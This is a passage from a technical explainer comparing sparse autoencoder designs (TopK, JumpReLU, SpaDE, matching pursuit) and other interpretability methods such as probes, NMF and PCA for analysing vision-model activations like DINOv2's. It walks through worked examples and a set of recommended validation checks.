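JumpReLU keeps scores above a learned threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. It isn't strictly a projection, because a projection moves each score to the nearest allowed value, whereas JumpReLU with a threshold of 1.5 sets a score of 1.4 to 0 even though 1.5 is closer. Hindupur and colleagues write it as the sum of a shifted ReLU and a step function, which is itself a shifted projection.

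The encoder also determines the shape of the region in which a feature is active. With ReLU and JumpReLU, the region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so a feature can respond to all rabbits and nothing else only if a flat boundary separates rabbits from everything else. With TopK, a feature is active where its score is among the k highest. Ignoring offsets, doubling an activation doubles all the scores without changing their order, so the region is a set of wedges that start at the origin. TopK can therefore separate concepts by the direction of their activations but not by their length.

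Suppose two concepts lie along the same direction, one at a length of 1 and the other at 3. A ReLU feature with a threshold of 2 isolates the longer one, but no threshold isolates the shorter one, because any feature active at 1 and inactive at 0 is also active at 3. The onion code in small recurrent networks, which marks a symbol's position by the length of its vector, causes this problem.

### Clusters that ordinary SAEs miss

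Hindupur and colleagues tested this on six clusters of artificial data points in a plane, spaced 60 degrees apart and alternately at distances of 1 and 3 from the centre. The three outer clusters form a triangle around the inner ones, so a straight line can separate an outer cluster from the other five, but not an inner one.

They scored each feature with F1, which combines precision (the share of the feature's active points that belong to the cluster) and recall (the share of the cluster's points on which the feature is active):

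F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

ReLU and JumpReLU reached the maximum score of 1 on an outer cluster but never more than 0.5 on an inner one. Any half-plane that contains an inner cluster also contains at least one outer cluster, so even the best half-plane would score only about 0.67.

TopK did fairly poorly on both clusters, which the theory doesn't explain. All six clusters lie in different directions, so TopK should have been able to separate them. One possible reason is that Hindupur and colleagues allowed at least four active features per point. Several features may then have each covered only part of the same cluster, which lowers each feature's recall.

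A second experiment tested concepts of unequal dimension. Five clusters in a space of 128 dimensions varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions, with the same total variance. TopK explained more than 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension, so a k of 8 was enough for the smallest cluster but too low for the others. ReLU and JumpReLU adapted better, because they can use more features on some points than on others. BatchTopK should also adapt better than TopK, because it sets only the average number of active features, but Hindupur and colleagues didn't include it in the comparison.

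### SpaDE

To handle both cases, they designed SpaDE, short for Sparsemax Distance Encoder. It gives each feature a prototype, which is a point in activation space, and computes the code from the squared distances between the activation and the prototypes:

z = sparsemax(−λ × squared distances)

Sparsemax is the projection onto lists of non-negative numbers that sum to one. Suppose three prototypes have squared distances of 0.2, 0.6 and 2 from an activation. The code is 0.7, 0.3 and 0 with λ = 1, but only the nearest prototype is active with λ = 5. The number of active features also varies with the activation, which can have one prototype nearby or many.

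SpaDE reached an F1 of 1 on both the inner and outer clusters. On the clusters of unequal dimension, one SpaDE setting made the number of active features almost equal to each cluster's dimension. In a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, SpaDE's best features matched the parts of speech perfectly. Hindupur and colleagues tuned the competing SAEs for the grammar test but reused SpaDE's settings from the synthetic data, so the tuning gave SpaDE no advantage.

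The vision experiment trained SAEs with 200 features on DINOv2's tokens for ten ImageNet classes. SpaDE had the most class-specific features, with an F1 of 1 for tench, English springer, French horn and gas pump. It also found parts of objects, such as the eyes, ears and snouts of dogs. But ten very different classes are likely to form separate clusters, which is the structure SpaDE is designed for. The dictionary also had fewer features than the 768 numbers in each vector, so the test is weak evidence about a model that stores thousands of concepts in superposition.

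SpaDE can also divide a concept into overly specific features if the code is too sparse. A bigger limitation is that the tests focused on mutually exclusive concepts, but a single patch can show fur, a shadow and the left edge of an animal at once. Hindupur and colleagues offer SpaDE as an example of how to design an SAE for a known structure and don't claim it is the best SAE in general.

SpaDE also needs a different test for whether it has recovered a curved concept. An ordinary SAE succeeds if a fixed group of atoms spans the space around the curve. Bhalla and colleagues point out that a method based on points, such as SpaDE, succeeds if its points are landmarks along the curve and the links between neighbouring landmarks reproduce its shape. Eight prototypes around a ring of orientations could therefore be a good result for SpaDE, whereas eight separate atoms for the same ring would count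 as shattering in an ordinary SAE.

### Choosing one atom at a time

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, replaced the one-step encoder with matching pursuit, an older algorithm for sparse coding:

1. Start with the whole activation as the remainder.
2. Compute the inner product of the remainder with every atom, and choose the atom with the highest value.
3. Add this value to the atom's coefficient, and subtract the atom's contribution from the remainder.
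4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds, or until the remainder is small enough.

The earlier example of three directions in a plane shows the advantage. When the first two concepts were both active at strength 1, projecting onto the atoms gave a reading of 0.5 for each. Matching pursuit starts with the same reading but corrects it:

| Round | Atom chosen | Amount added | First coefficient | Second coefficient |
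|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | second | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 | first | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| 4 | second | 0.19 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

With more rounds, both coefficients approach 1. The price is speed, because every round compares the remainder with the whole dictionary.

Costa and colleagues designed the method for hierarchical concepts. They cite evidence from language models that general and specific concepts, such as "bird" and "sparrow", occupy perpendicular spaces, while concepts at the same level, such as "sparrow" and "robin", may overlap. Suppose "bird" is (1, 0, 0), "sparrow" is (0, 1, 0) and "robin" is (0, 0.8, 0.6). A sparrow with the activation (2, 1, 0) gives a false reading of 0.8 for "robin". Matching pursuit subtracts "bird" first and then "sparrow", which leaves zero, so the reading for "robin" is also zero.

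An ordinary SAE has another problem with hierarchies, known as feature absorption. Since every sparrow is a bird, the SAE can use one fewer active feature by making the "sparrow" atom include "bird". The "bird" feature then becomes weak or inactive on sparrows, so anyone who uses it to find birds will miss the sparrows.

Costa and colleagues tested this on an artificial tree of 20 concepts. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs showed absorption. Matryoshka SAEs sometimes avoided it but distorted the angles between concepts at the same level. The matching-pursuit SAE recovered the whole structure when concepts at the same level had overlaps of 0 or 0.3, and part of it at 0.6. At 0.9 it kept the levels separate but lost the similarity between concepts within each level. The tree had only as many concepts as dimensions, so the test didn't involve superposition.

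Matching pursuit always reached a higher R² than ordinary SAEs at a similar L0 on real activations from SigLIP, DINOv2, CLIP and an ordinary vision transformer. It is therefore a good choice for reconstruction, but the higher R² isn't evidence that the models store concepts in hierarchies, because a better search should improve R² for many kinds of structure. Its dictionaries also overlapped more overall than those of ordinary SAEs, although the atoms active together on one token overlapped less. High overall overlap (coherence) is therefore not a fault in this type of SAE. Costa and colleagues found the same pattern of overlap in a language model with about a million weights.

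They also trained SAEs on images and captions together. Ordinary SAEs again learned mostly separate features for images and captions, whereas matching pursuit gave many shared ones. They suggest that the first rounds remove what is specific to images or captions, and later rounds describe what the two have in common.

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) builds a hierarchy of concepts into the dictionary. A small sparse autoencoder finds general concepts, and each general concept has its own smaller autoencoder for specific ones, which runs only when the general concept is active. This saves computation, but the design is based on how language models represent categories, and vision models may represent them differently.

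### Methods other than SAEs

A supervised probe needs labelled examples but no dictionary. It can find a concept that an SAE has split or missed, as long as some weighted sum of the activation's numbers predicts the label. The main risk is that the probe finds information the model doesn't use. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) trained probes on three models that answer questions about images, to tell roughly how far an object had turned between two pictures. At some layers, the probes beat the models' own answers by more than 20 points on a chance-adjusted score, so the models contained information that they failed to use in their answers.

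Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) approximates a table of activations A as ZD, where neither Z nor D contains negative numbers, so parts can't cancel each other out. It suits activations taken after a ReLU, as in InceptionV1, because these are never negative. DINOv2's activations contain negative numbers, so researchers use variants that allow them in D. On DINOv2, these variants were more stable than a TopK SAE but reconstructed the activations much less accurately. They best suit someone who wants a short list of broad parts and doesn't need a complete description.

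PCA of one image's tokens, which Fel and colleagues used on DINOv2, is the quickest way to see how a model divides up the picture, and it requires no training. However, its components must be perpendicular even when the concepts are not. If two concepts lie 60 degrees apart and vary independently by equal amounts, PCA returns their sum and difference, and neither component matches a concept. The components also change from image to image, so the third component of one photograph may be unrelated to the third of another.

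None of these methods shows how a concept came to be in a token. Fel and colleagues argue that one layer's activations may not be enough to separate a token's parts, and recommend using attention weights and earlier layers too. Attention adds up contributions from other tokens, so one can calculate how much each token adds along a feature's direction d:

contribution of token j through one head = αⱼ × (Wvⱼ · d)

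Here αⱼ is the attention weight and Wvⱼ is what the head writes for token j. Suppose a background patch has an "Elsewhere" feature, which is active around a rabbit but not on it. One head gives a weight of 0.6 to the rabbit's ear and 0.4 to a patch of grass, and the inner products with d are 3 and 0.5. The ear contributes 1.8 and the grass 0.2, so this head gets most of the feature from the rabbit. But the ear's token may already contain information from other parts of the image, so a full explanation has to repeat the calculation in earlier layers and account for the MLPs between them.

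The table summarises the options. It also includes block-sparse featurizers (BSFs), whose dictionaries consist of small groups of directions, and archetypal analysis, which describes tokens as mixtures of extreme points.

| Method | Assumption | What it recovers | How it fails | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU or JumpReLU SAE | A flat boundary separates each concept from the rest | Concepts that are clearly present or absent | Mixes concepts that no flat boundary separates | Images and text: readable features and successful edits |
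| TopK SAE | Concepts differ in direction and need equally many features | Similar concepts, at a chosen L0 | Describes high-dimensional concepts badly | Images and text: as above |
| SpaDE | Distance separates concepts | Clusters, even at different lengths | Can create overly specific features | Images: ten classes in DINOv2. Text: an artificial grammar |
| Matching-pursuit SAE | General and specific concepts are perpendicular | Hierarchies and overlapping atoms | An early wrong choice can affect later ones | Images: higher R² in four encoders. Text: one tiny model |
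| BSF | Each concept lies in a small flat space | Multidimensional and curved concepts | Can combine several concepts in one block | Images: InceptionV1, DINOv3 and SDXL |
| Archetypal analysis | Tokens are mixtures of extreme points | Extremes within an image | Also fits tokens that merely have few dimensions | Images: DINOv2, one image at a time |
| Supervised probe | Someone can label the concept | Whether the concept is readable | Can find information the model doesn't use | Images and text: often beats SAEs for known concepts |
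| NMF | Parts only add up | A few broad, stable parts | Leaves much of the variance unexplained | Images: stable but poor reconstruction in DINOv2 |
| PCA of one image | Tokens lie near a flat space with few dimensions | The layout of an image | Mixes overlapping concepts | Images: smooth maps in DINOv2 |
| Attention weights and earlier layers | A feature's content comes from traceable tokens | Where the content came from | Misses mixing in other layers | Images: mostly a proposal so far |

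The choice of method also depends on the model, partly because patch tokens differ between models. DINOv2's patch tokens usually represent their own part of the image, so they suit questions about where something is. CLIP's patch tokens often don't, so its CLS token is a safer place to start.

### Which checks should come first?

A sensible first check is to plot R² against L0 for several SAEs, with separate curves for patch, CLS and register tokens so that a few long vectors don't dominate the result. If matching pursuit needs far fewer atoms than TopK for the same R², TopK's one-step encoder was part of the problem. One trained matching-pursuit SAE is enough to draw a whole curve, because adding rounds never increases the error. TopK needs a separately trained SAE for each k, because its reconstructions can get worse when more features are active than in training.

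In *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (2025), a blog post about their work, Hindupur and colleagues warn against choosing an SAE by these curves alone, because different types of SAE can isolate different concepts and the curves can't show which concepts an SAE has found.

Next, one can train the same SAE from several random seeds and compare the features, giving more weight to those that contribute most to the reconstruction. The runs shouldn't start from the same cluster centres, because their features would then match before any training. The agreement between runs should also be compared with the level expected by chance. For a random direction in 768 dimensions, the closest of 32,000 other random directions typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.15. Learned feature directions concentrate in fewer dimensions, so the chance level for them is higher. If only a minority of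 the features that contribute most recur across seeds, a claim about any one feature needs evidence from outside the SAE.

A control with random weights tests whether a feature depends on what the model has learned. An SAE is trained and scored in the same way, on the same images, but with an untrained copy of the network. Images already have structure, so a feature for blue patches could appear even if the network had learned nothing. The random baselines of Korznikov and colleagues and of Klotz and colleagues test the effect of training the SAE, but not of training the model.

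To test whether single directions are enough, one can group features that respond to versions of the same thing, reconstruct activations from each group alone, and look at the shape they form. If the reconstructions from 16 edge features form a ring, a block is probably a better unit, while single directions may be adequate if they form 16 separate clusters. The test should include both the stable rank and the effective rank, since they can give very different dimensions for the same group. Counting active features separately for each concept also helps, because an average L0 of 30 could combine one concept that needs 5 features with another that needs 100.

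The last check tests causation by removing or changing a feature. The output should change in the expected way, and a change of the same size in a random direction should have much less effect. Testing the edit on images that also contain an unrelated concept shows whether it damages anything else. This check matters most for claims about how the model works, and it applies equally to probes, blocks and SAE features.

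### How would one study the orientation of an object?

An ordinary SAE is a poor first choice for studying how DINOv2 represents an object's orientation as it turns in the picture plane, because the SAE could split the circle of orientations among many features.

The search should include the middle layers. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) tested every layer of several vision transformers, including DINOv2, by averaging the patch tokens and comparing pairs of images. *PoseBench* (2026) reports that FoundPose, a system that uses DINOv2 to estimate an object's position and orientation, got its most reliable matches from an intermediate layer.

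A probe can then show whether the orientation is readable. *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations* (2026) trained two linear models, one to predict the sine of the angle and one to predict the cosine, which together determine the angle. A probe shouldn't predict the angle directly, because 359 degrees and 1 degree are only 2 degrees apart as orientations but 358 apart as numbers.

There is good evidence that linear classifiers can read some orientation from vision models' features. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) tested whether they could identify the angle between a handwritten character and a rotated copy from the features of both, choosing among nine angles from 10 to 90 degrees. Accuracy was 93.3% for DINOv2, 83.1% for CLIP and 78.3% for SigLIP, compared with 11.1% for guessing. But rotating a whole image turns its background and borders too, so a test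 of object orientation should also rotate the object on a fixed background.

*Rotated, but How Far?* used two useful controls. It tested every probe on objects absent from its training data, so the probe couldn't succeed by memorising how each object looks at each angle. It also trained probes on random labels, which reduced their scores from between 28 and 39 to slightly below zero.

A successful probe doesn't show how DINOv2 stores the orientation, because it could predict the sine and cosine well from a flat circle, a ring of separate detectors or a loop with several harmonics. To see the shape, one could rotate each object in small steps, average the activations at each angle and apply PCA to the averages. Symmetric objects need care. A plain rectangle, for example, looks the same after half a turn, so it should trace its loop twice in a full turn. If different objects share a loop, a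 BSF with blocks large enough for all the harmonics is a good way to look for it without labels. If every object has its own loop, orientation is not a single concept in this layer.

Finally, one would turn the activation along the loop and leave the rest unchanged. Let u and v be perpendicular directions of length 1 in the plane of the first harmonic, and let x and y be the activation's coordinates there, measured from the centre of the loop. Turning by an angle φ gives

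a′ = a + (x cos φ − y sin φ − x)u + (x sin φ + y cos φ − y)v

For x = 2, y = 0 and a quarter turn, the edit subtracts 2u and adds 2v. If the loop has second and third harmonics, the edit also has to turn the activation by 2φ in the second harmonic's plane and by 3φ in the third's. It should apply to every patch of the object. If the model uses the loop, later layers should respond as though the object had turned, and a classifier should still recognise the object. The control would be an equally large change outside the loop's planes.

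### When is an ordinary SAE enough?

An ordinary SAE is often enough to find an unexpected clue that a classifier relies on. For example, many ImageNet photographs of tench, a freshwater fish, show an angler holding the fish, so a linear classifier trained on DINOv2's activations might use hands to recognise tench. An SAE could reveal this even to someone who hadn't thought to check for hands.

A BatchTopK SAE can suggest which features a classifier uses to recognize tench. A researcher ranks the SAE's features by how much they add to the tench score and looks at the images that activate the top ones. If a feature for hands ranks near the top, the researcher removes it from the activations and, separately, covers the hands in the photographs. If each change lowers the score much more than the same change to a random feature of similar strength or a random area of similar size, the classifier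 probably relies on hands.

For this purpose, the researcher only needs a "hand" feature that is active on most hands and rarely on anything else, even if it doesn't perfectly describe how DINOv2 represents hands. Hands may have several dimensions, such as pose and size, and an SAE trained with another seed may divide them differently. If the SAE has split the concept, the researcher can remove several features together. In the six-cluster experiment, ReLU and JumpReLU isolated the outer cluster perfectly, so a more complicated method could not have done better there.

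Even if no suspicious feature appears, the classifier could still rely on a clue that the SAE missed. Once someone suspects a particular clue, a probe and edited photographs are a better test than a larger SAE.

### Should every model get the same tool?

A reasonable objection to choosing a method for each case is that it makes models hard to compare. If one group studies CLIP with an SAE and another studies DINOv2 with blocks, nobody can tell whether a difference in their results comes from the models or the methods. Researchers could also keep trying methods until one produces attractive features. Using a simple SAE with a standard recipe limits that freedom, and others can reuse the trained SAE instead of training their own.

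Hindupur and colleagues' results suggest that using the same tool on two models doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Suppose both models represent 100 concepts, but 40 of them aren't linearly separable in the second model. A ReLU SAE could find 100 concepts in the first model and 60 in the second. Concluding that the second model represents fewer concepts would be a mistake, because it only stores them differently.

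The advice to match the SAE to the structure of the activations is hard to follow, because that structure is usually what researchers are trying to discover. In their blog post on BSFs, Fel and colleagues describe such a method as a hypothesis about how a model's representations are structured. Researchers can therefore test a method against others without knowing the structure in advance, but the test has to be one that the method could fail.

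As a baseline, every study could include an ordinary SAE trained with a fixed recipe, and probes trained on the same labelled images for every model. The probes make models easier to compare because they don't depend on how an SAE divides up the activations. Researchers could then add a more specialised method, provided they decide beforehand how to judge it and test it on images that weren't used to choose it. If SpaDE or a BSF doesn't beat the ordinary SAE on such a test, the ordinary SAE is the better choice because it is simpler.
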